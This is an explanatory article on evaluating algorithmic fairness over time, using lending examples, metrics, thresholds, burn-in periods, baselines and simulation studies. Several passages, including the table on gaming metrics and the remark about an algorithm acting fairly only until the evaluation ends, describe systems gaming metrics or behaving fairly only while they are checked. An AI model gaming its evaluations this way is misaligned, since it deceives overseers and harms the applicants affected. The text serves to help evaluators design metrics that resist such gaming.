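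The bank can also exploit the averaging. If it gives its one red approval in the first step instead of the second, it still approves 1 of 101 red applicants, but the two gaps become 1 point and 100 points, and the average rises from zero to 50.5. A bank that trains its system to minimise the average gap therefore trains it to approve red applicants when few apply.

Xu and colleagues recommend adding up approvals and applicants over the whole period before dividing:

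pooled gap = | (approvals in A ÷ applicants in A) − (approvals in B ÷ applicants in B) |

Pooling makes the timing of an approval irrelevant, but it also lets opposite gaps cancel. A lender that favours A by 6 points in spring and B by 6 points in autumn can have a pooled gap of zero. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a server handing out doughnuts to ask when such events should balance out. Cancelling seems reasonable if a child who missed out on Monday gets an extra doughnut on Tuesday. It is harder to defend for loans, because the people refused in spring are mostly not the people approved in autumn. Where the people differ, the evaluator should pool only within each time step, then average the absolute values of the gaps.

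### Outcomes and the chances behind them

A lender's records show whom it approved, but an evaluator may want to know how likely it was to approve them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the two by treating decisions as tosses of a coin whose chance of heads can change. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if decision *i* is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that it would be positive. After *t* decisions, they define three measures:

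- outcome fairness = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ) / *t*
- bias fairness = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₜ) / *t*
- current fairness = *p*ₜ

Suppose a lender gives each of the first 100 applicants from a group a 50% chance of approval, then tightens its policy and gives the next applicant a 30% chance. If it has approved 53 of the 101, outcome fairness, the share approved, is 52.5%. Bias fairness, the average chance of approval, is 49.8% ("bias" here means a coin's chance of heads, not prejudice). Current fairness, the latest applicant's chance, is 30%, and it is the only one of the three that shows the policy has changed. To compare two groups, the evaluator computes the same measure for each and subtracts.

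The lender can calculate outcome fairness exactly from its log. The other two measures depend on probabilities that nobody observes, and a single decision is very little evidence of the probability of making it.

### Eight ways to summarise a series

Suppose an evaluator has measured a gap at every step, giving a trace *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₜ, and the threshold is *L*. For simplicity, the gaps are exact and unsigned.

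| Metric after *t* steps | Formula |
|---|---|
| Current value | *g*ₜ |
| Running average | *R*ₜ = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ) / *t* |
| Average increase | *R*ₜ − *g*₁ |
| Maximum increase | max(*g*₁, …, *g*ₜ) − *g*₁ |
| Frequency of violation | (number of steps with *g*ᵢ > *L*) / *t* |
| Time to first violation | the smallest *i* with *g*ᵢ > *L* |
| Cumulative excess | sum of max(0, *g*ᵢ − *L*) over all steps |
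| Expected value at horizon *h* | E[ *g*ₜ₊ₕ given *g*₁, …, *g*ₜ ] |

The formulas for average and maximum increase come from *FairSense*, which also suggests measuring how often violations occur and how quickly a system becomes biased. The last formula is a special case of a definition by Cano and colleagues, who take the expected value of any fairness measure *h* steps ahead, given everything that has happened so far.

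### Why a running average reacts ever more slowly

Adding one new reading to a running average changes it by

*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁ = (*g*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁) / *t*

If all values lie between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets is between -1 and 1, so the average can move by at most 1/*t* at step *t*. Cano and colleagues prove this bound for outcome fairness and bias fairness. After 10,000 decisions, the next one can shift the average by at most 0.01 percentage points.

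An older system can misbehave for longer before its running average shows it. Suppose a lender has a gap of 2 points for eight quarters, which then jumps to 10 and stays there. The running average passes a threshold of 5 in the fifth quarter after the jump. If the gap had been 2 for forty quarters before the jump, the average would not pass 5 until the twenty-fifth quarter after it, more than six years later.

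One remedy is to give old readings less weight. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply the weight of every past reading by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time a new one arrives. Their discounted average, written for the gap, is

*D*ₜ = (γ *d*ₜ₋₁ *D*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ) / *d*ₜ, where *d*ₜ = γ *d*ₜ₋₁ + 1 and *d*₀ = 0

Here *d*ₜ is the total weight of all readings so far. With γ = 0 the formula gives the current value, and with γ = 1 it gives the running average. For any γ below 1, the total weight never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the newest reading always makes up at least 1 − γ of the total. With γ = 0.9, the lender's discounted average passes 5 within five quarters of the jump, however long it had behaved well before.

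Kumar and Yeoh developed the method for systems that share out resources, and they justify it on both moral and computational grounds. If Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob then joins, a system that counts every past round in full may give Bob nearly all the resources until he has caught up. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of Alice's early rounds. This is a drawback where past harm still needs redress, because the harm fades from the metric even if no one has put it right.

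### Two lenders over eight quarters

Two invented lenders both have a threshold of 5 points.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at lender A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Running average, A | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.86 | 4.50 |
| Gap at lender B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Running average, B | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.14 | 4.25 |

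Lender A is over the threshold in quarters 4, 5 and 6, but its running average peaks at 5.00, without exceeding the threshold. Its gap is back to 2 by the end. Lender B never exceeds the threshold, but its gap has stayed at 5 for more than a year.

| Metric after eight quarters | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 2 | 5 | A |
| Running average | 4.5 | 4.25 | B |
| Average increase | 2.5 | 2.25 | B |
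| Maximum increase | 7 | 3 | B |
| Frequency of violation | 3 in 8 (37.5%) | 0 | B |
| Time to first violation | Quarter 4 | None in eight quarters | B |
| Cumulative excess (points × quarters) | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 0 | B |
| Expected value four quarters ahead, if the gap stays where it is | 2 | 5 | A |
| Expected value four quarters ahead, if the trace repeats from quarter 1 | 6 | 5 | B |

B's lead on most of the metrics is not a reason to choose it, because three of them depend on the threshold and B is exactly at the threshold. If the threshold were 4.9, B would have five violations and A would have three, although B's cumulative excess would still be only 0.5, compared with 6.3 for A.

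If 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group apply each quarter, each point of the gap means ten fewer approvals that quarter than under equal rates. Over two years, the group is short of 360 approvals at lender A and 340 at lender B. The running average measures this total, so it is nearly equal for the two lenders. With sampling errors like those above, the difference of 0.25 points between the averages could easily be chance. Cumulative excess counts only the 60 missing approvals above the threshold at lender A, and none of the 340 at B. This is sensible if harm begins at 5 points, as it might if a gap of that size makes people stop applying, but it ignores most of the harm if every lost loan matters equally.

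Discounting can produce either ranking, depending on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5, the discounted averages are 3.6 for A and 5.0 for B, so A is better. With γ = 0.9, they are 4.54 and 4.46, so B is slightly better. The order changes at a γ of about 0.86. An evaluator who chooses γ after seeing the traces can therefore choose which system ranks higher.

### Where the trace stops

The ranking also depends on how long the evaluator watches. If both gaps stay where they are for one more quarter, A's running average falls to 4.22 and B's rises to 4.33, so A ranks ahead of B.

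*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a reversal can happen with welfare programmes. In its model, a planner can help a fixed number of people at each step. On average, those who receive help become better off and everyone else becomes worse off. Richer people gain more from help and lose less without it. A planner who always helps the people for whom help makes the most difference can achieve higher average welfare at first than one who always helps the worst-off. But in the long run, average welfare grows at least as fast under the second planner, who eventually lifts everyone to a level where losses are small. The first planner keeps helping the same few people and leaves the rest to decline at the fastest rate.

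The result holds only if there is enough help to keep everyone's welfare from declining. If help adds at least 3 units of welfare and going without it subtracts at most 1, a person needs help in at least one step out of four to avoid decline. Ten people then need more than 2.5 places per step, so a budget of three is enough and a budget of two is not. Wu and colleagues show that when no policy can keep everyone from declining, the ranking reverses and helping those who gain most is better in the long run. In simulations that started from US Census Bureau survey data, helping the worst-off gave lower average welfare at first but higher average welfare later, so anyone choosing a policy after a short trial would have chosen the wrong one.

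An evaluator can forecast instead of waiting, but the forecast depends on an assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues describe a process that very rarely switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. After a long run with the first coin, an evaluator who assumes there is only one coin will confidently predict a long-run average of 90% heads, when the true average is 50%. They also show that nobody can forecast the long-run average without any assumptions, because a coin that has only landed tails might switch to heads for good at the next toss.

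For lender A, the forecast is either 2 or 6 points, depending on the assumption. An evaluator who thinks both are equally likely will report an expected gap of 4 points, which is below the threshold despite an even chance of a breach. The chance of exceeding the threshold at the horizon is therefore worth reporting alongside the expected value.

### What each metric suits and how a system can game it

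| Metric | Suits | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Checking how people are being treated now | Narrow the gap just before each measurement |
| Running average | Totalling harm when every step counts equally | Build up a good record, then let the gap widen |
| Average increase | Comparing designs that start with the same gap | Start with a large gap |
| Maximum increase | Harms where a single severe episode is unacceptable | Start with a large gap, or stay just below an earlier peak |
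| Frequency of violation | Rules on how often breaches may happen | Pack the harm into one huge breach |
| Time to first violation | Planning how soon a remedy must be ready | Delay the first breach, since nothing after it counts |
| Cumulative excess | Harm that grows with the size and length of a breach | Hold the gap exactly at the threshold |
| Expected value at a horizon | Acting before a breach happens | Choose a forecasting model in which the gap shrinks |

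A system trained to improve a metric may learn the same tricks without anyone intending it, as with the bank that approves red applicants on quiet days.

The two metrics that subtract the starting gap can mislead because they leave out any disparity present from the start. A lender whose gap is 8 points throughout scores zero on both, while lender B scores 2.25 and 3 with a gap that never exceeds 5. *FairSense* recommends average increase for studying trends such as equilibrium and oscillation, but one number cannot distinguish the two. Lender A's gap rose steeply and fell back while lender B's levelled off, yet their average increases differ by only a quarter of a point. An evaluator interested in the trend should plot the gap over time.

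Pairing metrics makes gaming harder. A lender can keep its cumulative excess at zero by holding its gap at the threshold, but its running average will still be high. If it instead keeps the gap small early on so that the average stays low when the gap later exceeds the threshold, its cumulative excess will grow.

A fixed end date weakens every metric in the table. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that an algorithm can act fairly until the evaluation ends at decision *T* and with bias afterwards. It satisfies the fairness requirement over the fixed horizon but fails it over an unlimited one. The evaluator can make this behavior harder by choosing the end date at random, or by computing the metric for every run of eight consecutive quarters for as long as the system is in use.

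## Setting thresholds that depend on time

In the coin model of Cano and colleagues, the general form of a target is a sequence of intervals, one for each time step. The metric must lie in the interval *I*ₜ at step *t*, and the evaluator sets each interval's width to suit the case. A bank sets such a sequence when it allows a gap of 5 percentage points in its first year and 3 from its second.

A sequence of thresholds can allow a flawed system into use on condition that it improves. Suppose a lender's old process has a gap of 15 points and its new model has a gap of 12. A fixed threshold of 5 would rule out both, and in practice the old process might continue. A sequence of 12, 10, 8, 6 and 5 over five quarters would admit the new model and commit the lender to fixing it, but someone would have to justify five numbers instead of one.

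Other forms simplify the sequence or limit something else, such as the total violation or the speed of change.

| Form | Condition on the gap *g*ₜ | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of intervals | *g*ₜ lies in *I*ₜ at every step | At most 5 points in the first year and 3 afterwards |
| Deadline | The gap is in range at step *T* | At most 3 points at the end of the second year |
| Periodic check | The gap is in range at steps *T*, 2*T*, 3*T* and so on | At most 5 points at the end of every year |
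| Running and limit ranges | The gap stays in a wide range after a burn-in and converges to a value in a narrow one | Within 5 points from the second quarter, and within 2 in the long run |
| Cap on cumulative violation | The sum of max(0, *g*ₜ − *L*) is at most *B* | At most 4 points × quarters above a threshold of 5 |
| Cap on the rate of change | *g*ₜ₊₁ − *g*ₜ is at most *r* | At most 1 point wider each quarter |
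| Margin over a baseline | *g*ₜ − *b*ₜ is at most *m* | At most 2 points wider than at launch |

### Deadlines and periodic checks

A threshold with a deadline applies at only one step. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company in a bilingual country that hires a customer service team one applicant at a time. The numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10% of the team's size, so a team of 20 can be split no more unevenly than 11 to 9. No customer is worse off if the first three hires all speak the same language, because the team has not started work, so the company only needs to check the balance when hiring ends.

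Deadlines are less suitable when people are harmed before the deadline arrives. COVAX, the international programme for distributing Covid vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate. Alamdari and colleagues note that its allocation algorithm accounted for what each country had already received.

Periodic checks suit regulators, who usually assess a system yearly or quarterly. The period has to be long enough for the target to be reachable. If three children share doughnuts that nobody may cut, their totals can be equal only after every third doughnut, so a check for equality after each one will fail. A system can also pass every check without its gap closing. *Towards Responsible AI* points out that some traces satisfy a periodic threshold but fail the usual long-run definition of fairness, which requires the bias to shrink towards zero. For example, a lender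 with a gap of 4.9 points at every annual check would always pass a threshold of 5.

The evaluator also has to specify whether a threshold applies to every run or only to the average over all possible runs. If a lender would favour group A by 10 points in half of its runs and group B by 10 points in the other half, its average signed gap is zero, but applicants experience only one run, which has a 10-point gap. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues therefore require the threshold to hold in every run.

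### A range to tolerate and a range to aim for

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, combine a strict long-term requirement with a looser one for the meantime. Their target has three parts:

- The burn-in, τ, is the number of decisions before the running range applies.
- The running range is where the metric must stay at every step from τ onwards.
- The limit range lies inside the running range and must contain the value to which the metric converges.

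In Cano and colleagues' main example, two companies bid equally for advertising space on a website, so each should get half of the advertisements. After the burn-in, company A's share may be anywhere in a running range of 0.4 to 0.6, which is what people will tolerate, but it has to converge to the limit range, here 0.5, which is what they want. A running range alone allows a system to stay at its edge. When Cano and colleagues simulated controllers that enforced only the running range, the average stayed inside it but tended to remain near the boundary.

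In formal verification, a field that uses mathematical proof to check how systems behave, staying in the running range is a safety property and converging to the limit range is a liveness property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a car crashing. A finite record of the system's behavior can prove a violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. No finite record can prove that a liveness property was violated, because the car might still arrive.

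An auditor can never report a breach of a limit range, because the range restricts only the long-run average. A lender whose average gap has been 30 points for ten years has not yet broken the rule, since the average could still converge to below 2 points. The evaluator can make the rule enforceable by adding a date by which the average must be inside the narrow range, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

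Any such date carries some risk of failing a sound system. Cano and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average will eventually enter the limit range and stay there with probability 1, provided it does not converge to the edge of the range. But they cannot name a step by which this is certain. The evaluator therefore has to choose both a date and an acceptable probability of failure, which Cano and colleagues call δ.

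The running range has no end date, and whether a system can stay inside it forever depends on the metric. An average over all past decisions becomes steadier as decisions accumulate, so a system can have a high probability of never leaving the range after the burn-in. A metric that starts afresh each quarter does not become steadier, so its chance of leaving the range at least once keeps growing. If that chance is an independent 1% each quarter, it reaches 33% over ten years and approaches certainty over longer periods.

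*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024), a paper on controlling systems subject to random disturbances, makes the same point about any constant risk per step. It therefore analyses the probability of leaving the safe range within *K* steps. A lender could set a threshold of the same form, such as at most a 5% chance that the gap exceeds 5 points within eight quarters.

### How long the burn-in should last

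Early averages vary widely by chance. Suppose the website tosses a fair coin to choose each advertisement, showing company A's on heads. After *t* tosses, the probability that company A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6 is the sum of C(*t*, *k*)/2ᵗ over every whole number *k* from 0.4*t* to 0.6*t*, where C(*t*, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in *t* tosses.

| Tosses | Numbers of heads within the range | Probability |
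|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 25 | 10 to 15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 160 to 240 | Over 0.999 |

A check after 25 tosses would fail nearly a quarter of fair coins, and a check after 100 would fail about one in 28. A running range is stricter than a single check because it also applies at every later toss. About 8% of fair coins leave the range at least once from the 100th toss onwards.

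A burn-in is sometimes necessary because no set of decisions can meet the target early on. *Energy Shields for Fairness* gives the example of an acceptance rate that has to lie between 0.6 and 0.7. After four candidates, the only possible rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all of which are outside that range.

The length of the burn-in for a gap between two groups depends on how many people apply from each. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate, near one half, its measured gap has a 95% chance of being within 5 points once about 770 people from each group have applied. A lender with 2,000 applicants per group each quarter reaches that number in about five weeks, but one with 100 per group needs nearly two years. If the true gap is 3 points instead of zero, the lender needs about 3,400 applicants per group for the same chance of measuring a gap within 5 points.

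The smaller group usually determines the wait. Cano and colleagues calculate how many decisions it takes before, with probability 1 − η, each group has at least half its expected number of applicants at every later step. If the smaller group makes up a share *r* of applicants, (8/*r*) × ln(4/η) decisions are enough. With η at 5%, this is 176 decisions if the smaller group makes up 20% of applicants and 1,753 if it makes up 2%.

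The evaluator can monitor the system during the burn-in by using a range that starts wide and narrows over time. For a fair coin, the range 0.5 ± 0.98/√*t* contains the proportion of heads about 95% of the time at any given large *t*, which is roughly 0.30 to 0.70 after 25 tosses and 0.40 to 0.60 after 100. The wide early range would usually catch a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, while a burn-in with no threshold would let it run for all 100 tosses.

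### A budget for violations

A cap on cumulative violation lets a system exceed the threshold for a while but limits the total violation. How much of this budget a system uses depends on how the evaluator adds up the violations. The table compares two lenders over eight quarters, with a threshold of 5 points. Lender A, from the earlier comparison, has gaps of 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 6, 4 and 2. Lender C has a gap of 6 for six quarters and 2 for the other two.

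| Method | Formula | Lender A | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Σ (*g*ₜ − *L*) | −4 | 0 |
| Positive parts (cumulative excess) | Σ max(0, *g*ₜ − *L*) | 6 | 6 |
| Squared positive parts | Σ max(0, *g*ₜ − *L*)² | 18 | 6 |

The plain sum lets good quarters offset bad ones, so neither lender appears to be in violation overall. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure that prevents this. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) squares the positive parts, so that one large violation counts more than several small ones with the same total. Squaring makes sense if harm grows faster than the gap, as it might if a 9-point gap drives applicants away and a 6-point gap does not.

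Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, apply a cumulative limit to a system that learns how people respond while it is already making decisions about them. They call unfairness at one time step "disparity" and measure it from 0 to 1. The system tries to minimise its losses while keeping the expected total disparity within an allowance. They call any excess over the allowance "distortion". For *K* episodes of equal length, it is equivalent to

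distortion = max[0, Σ (expected disparity in episode *k* − allowance per episode)]

Because the maximum is outside the sum, an episode with less disparity than the allowance offsets one with more, as in the plain sum above.

Yin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm's distortion is very likely to stay below a bound that grows roughly in proportion to √*K*, where *K* is the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles the bound, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The total excess can still grow without limit, so a group could suffer ever more harm in total from a system that satisfies the guarantee.

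Yin and colleagues accept early violations because strict fairness at every step can lead to a worse future. In one simulation, the population changed through the same kind of copying as in Raab and Liu's model. A policy that weighed immediate accuracy against equal approval rates violated equal approval rates more and more over time. The learning algorithms gave up some accuracy at first and steered both groups towards high qualification rates. One algorithm used a gradual version of a time-indexed threshold, in which the weight on disparity at step *t* of *H* was *t*/*H*. In a run of 150 steps, disparity had a weight of 10% at step 15 and 90% at step 135. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that violations may be hard to justify to the people affected, especially as the guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

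### Limiting how fast the gap widens

A cap on the rate of change can reveal a problem while the gap is still below the threshold. The simplest cap is a fixed number of points per step. On its own, this cap permits unlimited slow drift, since a gap that widens by 0.4 points a quarter grows by 8 points in five years without exceeding a cap of 0.5 points a quarter.

Control engineers have a version that becomes stricter as the system approaches the threshold. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) sets out the rule. If *h* is the remaining safety margin, each step must satisfy

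*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes a rule that lets a system lose at most a fraction γ of its margin to the threshold in one step. A system that starts within the threshold and always follows the rule never crosses it. With γ = 1, the rule is the same as an ordinary threshold.

For a lender, *h* is the threshold minus the gap. For the lender whose gap starts at 2 points and grows by 15% a quarter, with a threshold of 5 and γ = 0.2, the margin in the first quarter is 3 points, so the gap may widen by 0.6. It widens by only 0.3. By the end of the third quarter, the gap is 3.04 and may widen by at most 0.39 in the fourth, but it widens by 0.46. The lender therefore breaks the rule at the end of the fourth quarter, when its gap of 3.5 still passes the annual audit. The gap does not cross 5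 until three quarters later. With a fixed cap of 0.5 points a quarter, the warning would come one quarter later than with the proportional rule.

Sampling error makes a rate cap hard to use with quarterly readings. With 2,000 applicants per group, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a rise of half a point is too small to detect. Reducing the error to 0.25 points would take about 80 times as many applicants. Rate caps are therefore more practical for a platform that makes millions of decisions than for most lenders. They also assume that some action can always keep the system within the cap, but a lender may have no such action during a sudden recession.

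### A margin over the starting point or over no system

In *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, Quaresmini and Primiero (2023) study classifiers that infer gender from faces, a practice they oppose. They note that a label can be correct when the classifier assigns it and wrong later. They define a classifier as reliable over a time frame if the change in its error rate, ε, is less than π, a safe value that the user chooses.

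In Quaresmini and Primiero's example, the share of men the classifier mislabels as female rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so ε is 0.4 and the classifier is unreliable for any π up to 0.4. ε is the total change between two dates, not the change per step, although they call it a "change rate". Like average increase, it leaves out any fault present from the start. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, which also requires a correct label to be available for everyone throughout the period.

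Another weakness of a margin over the starting value is that the world may have changed for reasons unrelated to the system. In the next table, two invented lenders both launch with a gap of 3 points.

| | Gap now | Gap now if the system had never run | Change since launch | Difference made by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 6 | 7 | +3 | −1 |
| Second lender | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

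With a threshold of 1 point above the starting value, the first lender would fail even though its system reduced the gap, and the second would pass even though its system kept open a gap that would otherwise have narrowed. With a threshold of 1 point above the no-system value, the first would pass and the second would fail. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for unwanted side effects, illustrates the trade-off between the two baselines. A starting-state baseline needs no computation, but it counts all natural change as an effect of the system. A no-system baseline requires a second simulation, and in a random environment it produces a distribution of outcomes. For a real city, the no-system value is always an estimate, because nobody can rerun the city without its lender.

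*Low impact agency* (2023) reviews research on AI systems that disturb their surroundings as little as possible, and adds a third baseline, in which the system stops acting now. For a lender, comparing against this baseline would show whether continuing to use the model makes things worse from today, but it would leave out the harm the model has already done.

"No system" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the lender makes no loans, goes back to human loan officers or keeps its previous model. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a baseline of doing nothing doesn't penalize the system for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. It suggests using a more sensible default where one exists, such as having a car follow the road.

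A no-system baseline can also create bad incentives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes systems that are penalised for any departure from the baseline, so they complete their task, collect the reward and then undo the result. A lender's threshold can avoid this by penalising only a gap wider than the baseline's.

The previous model is often the most practical baseline because the lender has data on its effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that measures applicants' savings rates two years after its lending decisions. The bank could require a new model to keep the disadvantaged group's average savings rate at least as high as under the old one. The paper's method estimates the new model's effect from the old model's records, giving more weight to decisions that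 the new model would be more likely to make than the old one. The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected the data, and the bank must wait at least two years to collect it. If the old model was harmful, the new one can meet the threshold while doing as much harm.

### Who chooses, and who waits

Most of these methods leave the important numbers to the user. Quaresmini and Primiero let the user choose the acceptable change in the error rate, and Weber and colleagues let the user choose both the threshold and the tolerated probability of breaking it. In practice, the user is likely to be the organisation that operates the system. That organisation benefits from a long burn-in and a wide running range, which leave the people it refuses worse off.

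*Energy Shields for Fairness* describes the burn-in as both a technical and a value choice, using the example of a college admissions task force that waits two years before judging a new procedure. The task force can use statistics to determine whether two years of decisions are enough for a reliable verdict, but whether two years of applicants should bear the risk is a value judgment. Most students apply to college only once, so those who lose a place in the first year don't benefit if admission rates converge in the fifth.

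A long-run target can even be met without anyone making up for past harm. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another has taught 3.5. Their department has three courses to assign each semester. The fairness score is 1 minus the difference between their totals as a fraction of all the courses the two have taught, so it starts at 1 − 5/12, or 0.58.

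If the department now splits the courses equally, the first lecturer will always have taught five more courses than the second, but the score rises because the total grows. The score would take 163 semesters to reach 0.99. Discounting past semesters raises the score faster without changing anyone's workload or closing the five-course gap. Torres and colleagues found that the score reaches 0.99 after 26 semesters with a discount factor of 0.9, after 5 with a factor of 0.5 and after 2 with a factor of 0.25.

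The department could instead close the difference in two semesters by giving the second lecturer all three courses and then 2.5 of the next three. Either semester would look unfair if checked alone. This approach works because the same two people are involved throughout, which is rarely true of loans. An evaluator who wants past harm put right should therefore set thresholds on both the gap and the number of approvals still owed to identifiable people.

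### When the thresholds cannot all be met

A system can become certain to miss a target before the deadline. Suppose a lender must approve at least 40% of a group's first 100 applications, and it has approved only 9 of the first 70. Even if it approves the remaining 30, it will reach only 39%. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues give such a sequence of decisions an infinite expected cost, because no later decisions can meet the target. An evaluator can report the failure at that point instead of waiting for the deadline.

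Thresholds on an average can conflict with each other because the average moves slowly. If a lender has a pooled approval gap of 8 points after 1,000 applicants per group, it needs another 600 per group, approved at equal rates, to reduce the gap to 5 points, or about 1,670 more to reduce it to 3. A schedule that requires a 3-point gap after only 500 more applicants per group would force the lender to favour the group it had previously disadvantaged.

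Cano and colleagues give conditions in *Algorithmic Fairness* under which a sequence of intervals is achievable. A sequence for the average chance of approval is achievable if some value lies in every interval. A sequence for the share of people actually approved is achievable if there is one value *p* such that the interval at each step *t* contains the range from *p* − 1/*t* to *p* + 1/*t*, cut off at 0 and 1. To meet this second condition with *p* = 0.5, the interval must include at least 0 to 1 at the second decision, 0.4 to 0.6 at the tenth and 0.49 to 0.51 at the hundredth.

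A sequence that meets this condition may still be unacceptable. The method in Cano and colleagues' proof approves the next person if the share so far is at or below *p* and refuses them otherwise, without considering whether they can repay.

Small groups can also produce large gaps in approval rates that the lender can't avoid. If only one person from a group applies in the first quarter, the group's approval rate is either 0% or 100%. When the other group's rate is 50%, the gap is 50 points whatever the lender decides. The periodic guarantees in *Fairness Shields* therefore depend on enough people from each group appearing in each period.

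Different types of thresholds can also contradict each other. Suppose a lender starts with a gap of 12 points and must reduce it to 5 within four quarters, but a second rule limits any change to 1 point a quarter to avoid sudden shifts in who gets loans. The lender can reduce the gap only to 8 points by the deadline and needs seven quarters to reach 5.

Weber and colleagues designed their algorithm to return "No Solution Found" if the requirements conflict or if there is too little data to be confident of meeting them. This avoids presenting an unsafe model as safe, but someone still has to decide whether to relax a threshold, collect more data or leave the system unused. It is best to agree before launch on the order in which thresholds may be relaxed, because an operator who has seen the trace can choose to relax whichever threshold it is about to break.

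## Comparing designs and policies by simulation before deployment

After choosing a metric and a threshold, an evaluator still has to find a design that will stay within the threshold. Testing every candidate on real people would take years and harm some of them, so researchers usually test the candidates in a simulation. In a simulation of lending, a programmer can copy the lender's model exactly but has to make assumptions about how borrowers respond to it.

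### Running every combination of assumptions

*FairSense* is a tool that developers can use while a system is still on the drawing board. Its procedure has five steps.

1. Model the loop. The developer describes the model, the decision rule, the population and the way each decision changes that population. The changes are random, so a repaid loan might raise a credit score by a number drawn from a normal distribution.
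2. List the parameters. System parameters, such as the decision rule, are under the developer's control. Environmental parameters, such as the points a borrower loses by defaulting, are not. Each parameter gets a list of plausible values, and one choice of value for every parameter makes a configuration.
3. Simulate each configuration again and again until its average score is stable.
4. Score each trace with a long-term metric, such as the maximum increase in a gap since the first step.
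5. Rank the parameters. A regression predicts the score from every parameter and every pair of parameters, and shows how much of the variation in scores each one explains.

If *n* runs of a configuration have a mean score *M* and a standard deviation *s*, the simulation stops when

1.96 × *s* / (*M* × √*n*) < 0.05

At that point the margin of error is below 5% of the mean. If the gap rises by 4 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, nine runs are enough. If it rises by only 0.4 points with the same standard deviation, 865 are needed, so the designs that drift least can take longest to test. The rule accounts only for noise from random draws. If the assumed penalty for default is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

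The number of configurations grows quickly as parameters are added. The lending study had 768, from 2 decision rules, 8 settings for the bank's caution, 4 rewards for repayment, 4 penalties for default and 3 patterns of score change. To save time, the developer can simulate a sample in which every pair or every triple of values appears at least once. Ten yes-or-no parameters have 1,024 configurations, but 12 are enough to cover every pair. In the lending study, 135 configurations gave almost the same ranking as all 768, in 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

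### Lending, opioids and patrols

*FairSense* applies the procedure to three systems.

| System | Configurations | Gap measured | Average change over the run | Most influential parameter (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Approval rates of Black and white applicants | Up by 3.2% | Decision rule (76.5%) |
| Opioid risk scoring | 168 | Mean risk scores of women and men | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of model (96.8%) |
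| Predictive policing | 105 | Shares of predicted hotspots between districts | From 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of incidents discovered outside hotspots (68.9%) |

In lending, the choice was between maximising profit with and without an equal opportunity rule. The approval gap grew less without the rule. However, a factor can explain a large share of the variance and still have a small effect if little else varies, and the estimated difference in the regression was about 2.5 percentage points. The study also scored traces by the maximum increase in the gap, which ignores the wide gap that a profit-maximising lender usually has at launch.

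In the results for pairs of parameters, the gap under the equal opportunity rule depended on how cautious the bank was and how many points a borrower lost by defaulting. Both effects almost vanished under profit maximisation. A developer would therefore need to know the exact penalty for default if they chose the equal opportunity rule, but not if they chose the profit-maximising one.

The opioid study examines software that many American states use to flag patients at risk of addiction. NarxCare, a commercial product, gives each patient a score from 000 to 999, which doctors and pharmacists see before they prescribe. A patient who gets too little pain relief may visit more doctors, which raises the score. The study trained its own models on public hospital records and simulated this feedback loop. Models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, widened the gap between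 women and men by about 1.1 points more than neural networks did. The risk score at which doctors cut back a prescription was not among the top five influences.

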